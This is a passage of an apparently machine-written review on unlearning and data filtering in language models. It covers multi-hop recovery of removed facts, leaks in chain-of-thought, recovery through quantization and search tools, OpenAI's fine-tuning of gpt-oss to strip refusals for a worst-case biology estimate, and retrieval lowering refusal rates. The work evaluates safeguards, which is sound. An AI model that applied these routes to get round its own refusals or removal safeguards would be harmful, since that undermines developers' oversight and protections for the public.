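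The study compared gradient ascent and NPO with two methods that use a copy of the model overtrained on the target fact. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. The Who's Harry Potter method lowers the probability of words that the overtrained copy favours, without changing the original model's weights. The table shows the share of other facts each model kept once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8.

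| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama2-7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama3-8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost about 160 other facts when a single fact was removed. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without losing much accuracy, so most of this loss came from trying to remove the premises. The loss was greatest among facts close to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

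These results partly reflect the set-up. The methods trained only on the target fact, so they could remove its premises only as a side effect. A developer who knew the premises could put a whole minimal set into the forget set, which might do much less damage. In an invented family, a program can list these minimal sets, and it found between 6 and 17 of them for more than half of the facts. Nobody could make a similar list for virology, where the rules are uncertain and a skilled biologist may infer something from evidence that does not strictly imply it.

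The study also does not show that models make these inferences. Wu and colleagues checked which facts a model still knew and used the rules to calculate what followed from them, but did not ask the model to deduce the target. This matters little if the user is willing to do some of the reasoning, since someone who gets the father and husband facts out of a model can work out the rest.

### Questions that need several facts

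Other researchers have tested models' own ability to connect facts, using multi-hop questions, which need two or more facts to answer. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) describe *Breaking Chains* as the first study of unlearning to use such questions. For example, naming the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive requires knowing who runs Tesla and where he was born. A model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should no longer be able to answer.

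One study removed 523 facts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini and asked multi-hop questions that depended on them. Without extra training on material the models were meant to retain, both collapsed. With that training, the unlearning method NPO reduced the share of direct questions for which Llama still favoured the correct answer from 99.2% to 66.8%, but the share for multi-hop questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. The gap was wider on Phi, where accuracy fell from 89.1% to 36.6% on direct questions but rose from 81.4% to 88.5% on multi-hop questions, possibly because the extra training taught Phi more about this kind of question.

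The proposed fix, MUNCH, uses GPT-4o to break a multi-hop question into simple ones, which the original model answers. It then measures how unlikely each answer is according to the unlearned model, and declines to reply if any answer is unlikely enough. Adding MUNCH to NPO cut Llama's multi-hop accuracy on the forgotten facts from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also lowered its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep from 95.4% to 86.2%. Because MUNCH needs the original model, with all its knowledge, to answer the simple questions, it only filters the output and does not remove knowledge itself.

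Later work found a way to train a model so that it fails multi-hop questions too. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and trained models to forget them using direct questions only. They then tested the models on paraphrases, on inverse questions, which reverse the relation, and on questions with two or three steps. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with a term that protects up to ten closely related facts:

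loss = forget loss on the target + λ × prediction loss on its neighbours

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the neighbours. In the table, the forgetting scores run from 0, where the model's replies contain the whole correct answer, to 1, where they share no wording with it. The last column measures overlap with the correct answers on unrelated facts, so higher is better there too.

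| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| with gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| with NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| with NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| with NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
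| with NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NEDS did far better than NPO at every kind of forgetting, but kept less unrelated knowledge. On Mistral, plain NPO did about as well as NEDS on multi-hop questions and better on inverse ones. Mistral was already poor at multi-hop questions before unlearning, so there was less for either method to remove.

The perfect multi-hop scores are a little suspicious. Some of the chains lead from a film to its director and then to a country, and a model that had lost only one link would still sometimes name the right country. The model's replies almost never overlap with the correct answer, which suggests that training taught it to avoid that answer or to give no sensible answer at all.

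Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested a wider range of reasoning. Besides chains of facts, their questions require a model to apply a general rule to a case, recognise something under another name, find what several descriptions have in common, eliminate alternatives, or reason backwards from a consequence that is false. They tried six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Their forgetting score is

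1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

It is 100% if the model can no longer answer any of the questions and 0% if nothing has changed.

Scores varied widely with the type of question. On Llama, gradient ascent scored 72.0% on direct questions and 82.8% on chains, but only 33.3% on questions that involve eliminating alternatives. The task vector method scored 63.5% on chains and 27.6% on backward reasoning. A test that used only chains would have made both methods look much better than they were. A newer method, attention shifting, scored only 5.8% on direct questions, so it had hardly removed anything. It scored −54.8% on questions about applying a rule, meaning Llama answered more of them correctly afterwards.

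Some of these differences may come from the questions themselves, because ruling out alternatives gives a model with no memory of the fact a better chance of guessing it.

No method made the model forget thoroughly, kept the removed facts from being recovered, and preserved good general reasoning. PALU, which makes the model less certain about the first words of an answer, resisted recovery well on Llama but roughly halved the model's score on a broad reasoning test. The paper is also inconsistent about how much PALU removed, giving an overall forgetting score of 93.0% in one place and only 21.0% on direct questions in another.

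### Facts that surface in written reasoning

Reasoning models can also reveal a removed fact in their chain of thought. The R-TOFU benchmark (Yoon et al., 2025) adds written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors, so researchers can score the reasoning and the answer separately. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) describe asking an unlearned model what had inspired an author called Kalkidan Abera. In its reasoning, the model recalled that she was an Ethiopian health writer and named one of her books.

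*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) compared several repairs on this benchmark. AnswerIDK trains a model to end with "I don't know", and ReasonedIDK also trains it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. R²MU (Wang et al., 2025) extends RMU to the reasoning steps and adds training on mathematical reasoning to preserve general reasoning ability.

Li and colleagues propose a method called CiPO, which first has the model invent a false answer and plausible reasoning that leads to it. CiPO then trains the model to prefer these to its current output, repeating the comparison as that output changes.

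The table shows their results on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after removing 1% of the data. Forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more was forgotten. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.12 | 0.06 | 61.7% | 51.9% |
| AnswerIDK | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0% | 23.3% |
| ReasonedIDK | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0% | 23.4% |
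| R²MU | 0.49 | 0.46 | 49.2% | 37.0% |
| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.55 | 56.2% | 51.4% |

With AnswerIDK, the model usually left the fact out of its answer but revealed it in its reasoning. The same happened in a test on real public figures, where accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 80.0% to 5.4% but the leak score for the reasoning fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Developers could prevent some of this exposure by hiding the chain of thought from users, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it.

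Unlearning may not have caused the zeros on GSM8K. The public version of the R-TOFU model scores 0% on GSM8K and 23.6% on MMLU before any unlearning, almost exactly what the two refusal methods scored. Li and colleagues report that they trained their own starting model to avoid this problem, but the scores are similar enough to make the comparison doubtful.

CiPO did little damage to the model's general ability, but the removal was far from complete. The model's answers and reasoning still overlapped considerably with the material it was meant to forget. On the questions about public figures, accuracy on the facts to be removed fell to 31.8%, while accuracy on the facts to be kept rose slightly, from 79.1% to 81.5%. CiPO works by teaching the model falsehoods, which an ordinary user could mistake for facts.

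R²MU is meant to disable a model's reasoning about a subject. Maccoby and Wang found that it removed all the targeted information from the answers, but mostly because the model failed to produce answers. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors, the reasoning broke down, often into an endless repetitive loop. General performance fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. Li and colleagues found milder damage but also much weaker forgetting. The two teams used different starting models and scoring methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

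REDaCT avoids the breakdown by leaving the weights unchanged. A small classifier reads the finished reasoning sentence by sentence and finds the first one that reveals a forgotten fact. The system cuts the text at that point, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. In tests, REDaCT removed every forgotten fact from the answers, scored at least 0.977 for the reasoning, and kept general performance within 0.016 of the original. Responses to questions about forgotten material took about 6% longer.

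These scores are high partly because Maccoby and Wang trained the classifier and the steering signal on reasoning about the same questions. On new, indirect questions, the answers still revealed nothing, but the reasoning score fell to 0.921 on the smallest set of authors, and 7% of the replies were incoherent. REDaCT therefore seems able to block particular facts without harming other reasoning, but like any monitor around a model, it does not protect open-weight models.

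### Memory or inference

When an unlearned model reveals a fact it was meant to forget, it may have inferred the fact from others, or the fact may still have been in its weights. Most of the experiments above cannot distinguish between these explanations because their unlearning was imperfect. After Choi and colleagues applied NPO to Llama, the model still favoured the correct answer to two-thirds of the direct questions, so it is unsurprising that it could also use those facts in longer chains.

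The recovery tests in Leak-Resistant Unlearning suggest that models remember removed facts rather than infer them from the facts that remain. Qian and colleagues tried to recover the facts by sampling many answers instead of taking the most likely one, by repeating key words in the question, and by quantization, which rounds the weights to coarser values. None of these methods gives the model new information. Yet after gradient ascent or NPO, quantization alone restored between 77.7% and 86.9% of the forgotten answers to direct questions across the three models, probably because rounding erased the small changes that unlearning had made. If so many facts were still in the weights, the models could have leaked them in answers to multi-hop questions without inferring them.

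Most chain questions are also a poor test of whether a model can rederive a removed fact. If the removed fact is who runs Tesla, a chain question might ask where Tesla's chief executive was born. A correct answer may show that the model still knows who runs Tesla, but not that it deduced this from other facts. Sometimes the model can answer correctly without knowing the intermediate fact. When Choi and colleagues asked the original Llama model which continent the home country of the rugby club Castres Olympique is in, it placed the French club in the United Kingdom and still correctly answered Europe.

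Leaks in written reasoning raise the same problem. The model that named Kalkidan Abera's book recalled the title rather than working it out from her nationality and her interest in health. Written reasoning may help a model infer facts, but in this example it gave the model more opportunity to repeat what it had memorised.

A better test would include a model that had learned all the premises but never the target. The main results of the unlearning studies above do not include one. The CiPO paper comes closest, because it scored the DeepSeek model before fine-tuning it on the invented authors. The overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after. The lower score is a useful measure of how high a model can score through common wording and guesswork. But at that stage the model had not learned the other facts about these authors either,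 so it had nothing to infer from.

The invented families would allow a proper control. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on all 700 facts and then make it unlearn that Camila's child is Wyatt. They could fine-tune another copy on only the other 699 facts, and ask both copies who Camila's child is. If the second copy answers correctly more often than chance, it must be inferring the answer. Suppose that, over many such targets, the unlearned copies answered 60% of questions correctly and the copies never trained on the target facts answered 45%. The 15-point difference would suggest that the unlearned copies had retained some of those facts.

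### Inference across training documents

Some research outside unlearning avoids this problem by testing for facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. Because the researchers had invented the code, the models could not have learned from earlier training which city it stood for.

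The results were similar for other hidden patterns. A model trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the mathematical function that connected them. These are clearer examples of inference than any of the unlearning results, because the models had to combine many separate training examples.

Inference from the remaining facts matters most for data filtering. A filter may catch every document that states a hazardous fact but miss hundreds that each contain a small hint, and a model might infer the fact from these hints during training. Fine-tuning to remove only the stated fact would leave the same hints in place.

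The ability was unreliable, however, especially with smaller models and more complex patterns. The tasks were also unusually favourable, because every distance in the training data pointed to the same city and the model already knew a great deal about Paris. Hints about how to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure would be scattered among irrelevant or contradictory material, and might not determine the answer at all.

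When a model can infer removed facts from those that remain, the argument that removal makes misuse easier to monitor is weaker. A model that made the inference during training can state the conclusion immediately, without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read.

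## Whether web search and tools make removal pointless

A model that cannot recall or infer a removed fact may still be able to look it up. If the fact is on a public web page, a search tool can put that page in the prompt without the user having to find it, and the open-book test showed that filtered models answer well when given the right text. Removal then matters only if the model searches worse without the missing knowledge, or if the search tool cannot reach the material.

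### How a search agent finds an answer

A search agent is a language model that can call tools several times before it answers. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides the process into four stages. The model writes a query, a tool retrieves a document, the system adds the document to the prompt, and the model writes its response. On a hard question, the agent repeats the first three stages many times, using what it has just read to write the next query.

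*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, gives every model three simple tools: a search engine that returns up to ten results, one that opens a whole page, and a Python environment.

*DeepStress* (2026), another study of search agents, uses two sets of questions that differ in how much work they require. HotpotQA questions take a few steps through Wikipedia. BrowseComp-Plus questions are built backwards from an answer by listing conditions that it meets, so the agent has to combine many documents and avoid misleading ones. One might ask for a botanist who trained in a certain city, named a plant that others later renamed, and fell out with a museum. No single page matches the whole description, but an agent could search for renamed plants, follow the references on a promising page to a biography, and check the quarrel in a history of the museum.

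Agents can keep searching for a long time. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that an open-weight model of that name scored 69.0 on BrowseComp, the benchmark on which BrowseComp-Plus is based. The model could take up to 1,000 steps on a question. When the gathered text reached 72,000 tokens, the system discarded it so that the model could continue.

### What the agent still needs to know

After removal, an agent can still open pages and follow links, but its choice of search queries is more likely to be affected. Someone who has never heard of a technique cannot search for it by name, and a model may have the same difficulty. The Deep Ignorance filter picked out documents by their technical terms, so the filtered training data contained less of the vocabulary that a good query would use.

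An agent also has to judge what it finds. If two papers disagree about a method, a virologist may know which laboratory is reliable or which result others failed to repeat. A model without that background might rely on whichever page ranks higher or is worded more confidently. It may also stop searching too early because it fails to detect that something is missing.

Search agents seem to rely on stored knowledge. Models score lower and rank differently on LiveBrowseComp, which limits how much stored knowledge can help, than on the older BrowseComp. According to its developers, Step 3.5 Flash tended to answer open-ended research questions from its own knowledge instead of searching extensively. Some apparent search skill may therefore come from stored knowledge, which removal could take away.

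This handicap probably shrinks as the agent reads. A review article contains the names of techniques, the main authors and a list of references, so an agent that finds one can write much better queries. A user who knows the field can also supply the terms at the start. Removal should therefore hinder search most when the user is new to the field.

### Unlearned models with a search tool

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small Qwen models unlearn facts about 100 famous people or the Harry Potter books, then measured how much of this material the models could reproduce with and without tools such as web search. Higher scores in the table mean that a model reproduced more of what it was meant to forget. Rejection tuning trains a model to decline questions about the target, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one kind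 of answer to another.

| Subject, model and method | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 57.7 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 61.1 |
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B, rejection tuning | 57.7 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 67.5 |
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B, DPO | 57.7 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 67.1 |
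| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

With tools, every unlearned model recovered much of the material, and on famous people all of them scored higher than the original model did without tools. But tools also helped the original models, so the fairest comparison gives tools to both. On famous people, NPO lowered the score by 13.1 points without tools and by 6.0 with them, so tools roughly halved the effect of unlearning.

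Gradient ascent was more robust to tool use. It lowered the model's score by 11.9 points without tools and 13.5 with them. On plain questions about the people targeted for removal, tools raised the original model's score from 55.2 to 79.8, but raised the score of the model treated with gradient ascent only from 38.1 to 39.8. The treated model could still use tools to answer questions about related people, so it may have lost the ability to use pages about the targeted ones, as happened to the models in Peng and colleagues' tests.

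Famous people and Harry Potter are easy to look up, and a question that names a person contains a good search query. These tests therefore show little about whether a model can find a specialised paper that it does not know exists.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly shows that small models can use tools badly. When two unlearned models were given a search tool over pages about invented authors, average scores fell from 29.7% to 12.9% on removed facts and from 34.9% to 17.3% on facts the models were meant to keep. One of the models often returned a blank answer. The drop on removed facts appears to contradict the earlier result, but according to a caption in the paper, the pages never included the removed authors, so search could not have recovered those facts.

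### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is closer to a realistic attack because OpenAI trained a much stronger model to search for hazardous biology. The simulated attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero with no loss of general ability.

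For the biological attack, they continued this training with a web browser, so the model learned to alternate between reasoning and reading pages. The training material included WMDP questions, browsing tasks from OpenAI's research agent, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

The resulting gpt-oss model was about as capable as OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 on one by a single point and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, it was similar to o3 on average. It also scored about three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

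OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The maliciously trained version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests some existing open model did about as well as the released version without browsing. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little biological risk to what was already available. It had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated what they could do. The comparison dates from August 2025, and open models have improved considerably since then.

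OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals but does not give separate figures for them, so it is hard to say how much browsing contributed. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, so much of the gain there must have come from removing refusals.

Web browsing did little to help gpt-oss with cyberattacks. OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag hacking contests and let it use the web, but it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI had blocked sites that contained solutions, so the model could not look up the answers. It usually failed because it managed its time poorly, had trouble using its tools or gave up too soon, and more browsing would not have fixed these problems.

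The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had halved the weight of some biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After OpenAI trained both to comply with harmful requests, they did about equally well on biology. The halving thus seems to have had little effect, but it is much milder than removing the data, and the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI accepts that training gpt-oss on the weapons-related documents it had filtered out might have increased the model's abilities further. Researchers would have to give the same browser to filtered and unfiltered versions of one model to find out whether browsing makes up for missing documents.

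### Retrieval also weakens refusals

A search tool can make a model more likely to help as well as better informed. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Retrieval improved factual answers. In one test, access to Wikipedia raised the average quality of a Llama model's answers from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale.

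The models also refused fewer harmful requests with retrieval. On one set, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%, depending on the agent. On another set, a Mistral model's rate fell from 86% to 47%. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering usually restored some of the refusals, but rarely all of them.

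A single retrieved document was enough to produce most of the effect in Llama. Better retrieval did not strengthen the effect, even when the agent became almost three times as likely to find the right documents. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise lead the model to treat a request as a task to complete, so it gives less weight to whether it should help. They measured refusals and harmfulness, which do not show whether the models gained any dangerous knowledge.

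Nawal and colleagues found a similar effect in eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Even pages that warned against a harmful act increased the models' compliance by an average of 25% compared with having no page. They report that the harmful content in the answers came from the model, not the page. If so, a search tool can make removal more useful, because the page weakens the refusal and the model then answers from memory. A model that had lost the relevant facts would have less to disclose, unless the page supplied them.

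Research agents, which search at length and write a report, also do worse on scientific hazards. *SciHazard* (2026) compared 31 systems, including ordinary chat models, agents and models specialised for science. The agents refused far less often than standard models, and their average harm score was 32.3% higher. Some of that difference must come from the lower refusal rate, so the figure does not isolate the effect of what the agents learned by searching.

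### Whether people could search for themselves

In reply to the objection that search undoes filtering, O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous material, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model probably offers limited uplift. On this view, search does not make removal pointless, because the facts it recovers were already easy to find.

The reply can be written as a subtraction:

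uplift = chance of success with the model and search − chance of success with search alone

The model's contribution excludes anything the person would have found anyway. It consists of finding sources the person would have missed, combining them, and explaining them. The argument that web search makes removal pointless is strongest when one clear, easily found page contains everything the person needs.

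The argument that web search makes removal pointless is weaker when the information is scattered. Suppose a project depends on five documents and a person searching alone has a 60% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the person finds all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). An agent with a 90% chance of finding each finds all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If removing knowledge made the agent choose worse queries and cut its chance to 75% per document, it would find all five about 24% of the time. In this example, the agent helps substantially even though every document is public, and removal reduces that help but doesn't eliminate it.

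Real searches are less tidy, because one good document often leads to the next. But evidence from novices also suggests that people with web access can't always use it effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices did far better on practical virology questions with language models than with the web alone, so the models must have provided something the novices could not get from a search engine in the time they had.

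That result does not show whether the model's contribution came from stored facts, which removal could take away, or from skill at reading and explaining. A direct test would need three groups of novices: one with only a search engine, one with a filtered model that can search, and one with an unfiltered model that can search. Comparing the first two groups would measure what the model adds without the removed knowledge, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of removal. Neither Zhang and colleagues' study nor the laboratory trial that compared models with the internet alone included a group with a filtered model that could search.

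Removal is least likely to reduce the uplift that comes from explanation, because a filtered model can often explain a paper using its text and general biology. If the difficulty is a practical detail the paper leaves out, the model needs either the missing knowledge or another source.

### Material that search cannot reach

Removal may be most useful for material that is hard or impossible to find with an ordinary search tool. A paper may be behind a paywall, its author may have taken it offline, or it may be an old report that no search engine ranks highly. If such a document is in the training data, the model may retain its contents, and filtering it out removes knowledge that search does not easily replace.

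These barriers stop only some people. A university researcher can download a paywalled paper and paste it into the prompt, while a person without a subscription may see only the abstract.

Unpublished knowledge was probably never in the training data, so there is nothing to remove. OpenAI tried to test such knowledge by asking scientists with doctorates to write down protocols they had used in the laboratory but that nobody could find online. The scientists then described errors, many involving physical technique, for a model to diagnose. gpt-oss did worse than the experts even after training with a browser. But both the original and the retrained versions did significantly better than the rival open models, so general knowledge and reasoning can partly make up for a missing document.

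### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The developer of a hosted model can control its search tool as well as its weights. The developer can block websites, screen queries, check pages before the model reads them, and reserve full access for approved users. OpenAI did this on a small scale in its cyber tests. It asked o3 several times to list websites that published solutions, then blocked those sites. It also blocked any page containing the answer to a challenge, and saw no cases of the model cheating through its browser.

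This was feasible because each challenge had a known answer. But hazardous biology is spread across thousands of legitimate papers, and blocking every virology journal would make the tool useless to virologists. A user can also search in an ordinary browser and paste in the text, though they would have to find it themselves and the developer's classifiers could still scan it. For a hosted model, removal and restricted search therefore support each other, since the model cannot recall the material and the user has to do more of the searching.

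None of these controls applies once a user has downloaded the weights. The user can attach any search engine, load a private collection of papers, and run the model for as long as they can pay for the computing. The developer can only try to build the restriction into the model itself.

Chen and colleagues propose giving the model simulated tools after ordinary unlearning and using reinforcement learning to discourage it from looking up the forgotten subject. The model gets +1 if it refuses or gives an uninformative reply, and −2 if its answer reveals the fact. It loses half a point for searching for the fact, even if the search finds nothing. Rewards for correct answers on other subjects keep the model from avoiding tools altogether.

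On famous people, this reduced the NPO model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 it had scored from memory. On Harry Potter, the scores fell from 29.8 to 15.8 on the smaller model and from 32.9 to 22.4 on the larger one. The model still used unrelated tools well.

The method assumes that the user controls the prompts and tools but does not retrain the model. OpenAI's success in removing gpt-oss's refusals suggests that an attacker who retrains a model could quickly remove its trained tendency to avoid searching. That tendency may still stop a novice who uses the model as released.

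Filtering should survive such retraining better. The filtered model may still be poor at choosing what to search for, but its user can have an unfiltered model write the queries and judge the results. Removing knowledge from one open-weight model therefore achieves little if equally capable models that still have it are free to download.

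## Whether models can produce hazardous knowledge absent from their training data

A model without documents or search has only its remaining knowledge and its ability to reason. Whether it can work out a hazardous fact from these depends on how people first discover such a fact.

Some facts can be worked out from others. Anyone who can divide can find that 8,051 is 83 times 97 without having read it. A flaw in a computer program can also be worked out by reading the code, because the code determines what goes wrong. Other facts have to be observed. For about thirty years, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. Nobody could have corrected the number by reasoning from the rest of biology, and it stood until two researchers counted 46 in 1956.

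In Shumailov and colleagues' terms, an observed fact is more like an axiom than a theorem. Once it is removed, the model can recover it only from a source or an experiment. Roger relied on much the same distinction when he judged that virology would be hard to rediscover and that classes of software flaws would be easier.

### Counting the missing information

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 variants of a protein and finds that one works far better than the rest. Identifying that variant takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If nothing in the model's remaining knowledge favours one variant over another, the model has none of the four bits and will guess right one time in 16, however long it reasons, because reasoning can only use information the model already has.

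Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Let F be the fact, K everything the model has to work with (its weights and the prompt), and A the answer it computes from K. Then

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; K)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If K reveals nothing about the fact, the answer doesn't either.

The odds of guessing correctly fall quickly as such facts add up. A procedure that depends on ten independent choices of this kind takes 40 bits to specify, so a blind guess gets all ten right about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts. By contrast, the number 8,051 determines its own factors, so a model that cannot find them needs more computing or a better method rather than more information.

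Most scientific facts lie between these two cases. If a model can use general knowledge of proteins to rule out 14 of the 16 variants because they would not fold properly, it has three of the four bits, and one experiment can determine the last. For the ten-step procedure, the number of combinations falls from a trillion to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the user can test each step separately, ten experiments are enough. Reasoning can thus greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to rediscover a removed fact, even when it cannot produce the fact by itself.

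Computing power also limits which facts can be derived. The laws of physics determine how a molecule behaves, but for most molecules of biological interest nobody can do the full calculation, so chemists measure instead. A model can easily write down a formula for a molecule that nobody has made, because the rules of bonding are general, but the formula doesn't settle whether the molecule is stable, poisonous or possible to make. Programs that predict toxicity learn from measurements on other molecules, and their prediction for a new one is an estimate until someone tests it.

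### Software and mathematics

Public databases list known software vulnerabilities by product and version. If a developer filtered all of these entries out of the training data, the model would be unable to recall which versions of a program are open to attack. But it could still write code, and given the source code of a new program, it could look for flaws, including unreported ones that were never in the databases.

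OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown software flaws, which would be absent from its training data. Removing a list of known flaws from a model may hinder an attack on software that its owner never updated, but the attacker can look that list up.

Experiments are also quick in software. A model can test a suspected flaw by running the program and checking whether it crashes. If the code is hidden on someone else's server, the model can't derive the flaw from the text and has to send inputs and observe the responses. Each attempt still takes only a fraction of a second, while a virologist may wait days for a comparable amount of information.

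Mathematics is the clearest case of knowledge that can be derived by reasoning alone, because a theorem deleted from the training data still follows from the axioms. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof without any experiment, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. Few theorems are dangerous in themselves. A fast method for factoring very large numbers would be an exception, because widely used encryption depends on nobody having one.

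### Genome and protein models trained without viruses

Biology allows a more direct test, because developers of specialised models have left out a whole class of data and measured what the models could still do. A genome language model learns to predict DNA letter by letter, much as a chatbot's underlying model predicts text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained one on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. For safety, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

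Despite training on an enormous amount of other biological data, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of those viruses poorly. Its scores for mutated bacterial and human proteins correlated with laboratory measurements of how well the proteins worked, but its scores for mutated proteins from viruses that infect humans did not.

It is hard to say how much of this weakness came from the filter without an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with smaller models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins, for the same number of steps. They measured how well each model's ranking of the effects of mutations matched experiments, using a correlation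 that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

The correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest unfiltered model than in the smallest. Among models trained without viral proteins, the gain was 0.071, or 36% as much. For non-viral proteins, the two sets of models gained almost the same amount. Roughly a third of the larger models' gain on viral proteins may therefore have come from training on proteins of other organisms, though the 95% interval is 13% to 60%. The filter also left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so part of that third may come from learning from those similar proteins rather than from general principles.

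The filter reduced the accuracy of protein stability predictions less than that of viral fitness predictions (how well a mutated virus or protein performs). This would be expected if stability depends on physics common to all proteins, while fitness depends more on how a particular virus interacts with its host. The loss also varied widely across virus families. In the largest models, correlation fell by 0.124 on average, but by 0.342 for retroviruses and by almost nothing for some other families. A filter can therefore lower average performance but have little effect for a given virus, either because the model can infer what was removed or because it would have learned little from that data anyway.

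Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost for the largest model at between $47 and $79 for the most expensive task. However, the model relearned the missing information from the sequences, which an attacker would need to have. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis from the AI governance institute GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when the data is public and the weights are open.

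A harder test is whether a fine-tuned model can handle viruses that were missing from the fine-tuning data too. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of about 4.

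| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training viruses | Perplexity on the 12 unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits the model still needs to predict each letter of a genome. Fine-tuning reduced this by about 0.83 bits for the viruses in the training set (log₂ 3.84 − log₂ 2.16) but by only about 0.11 bits for unseen viruses, so most of what the model learned was specific to the genomes it was trained on. On unseen viruses, the difference from the phage control was not statistically significant.

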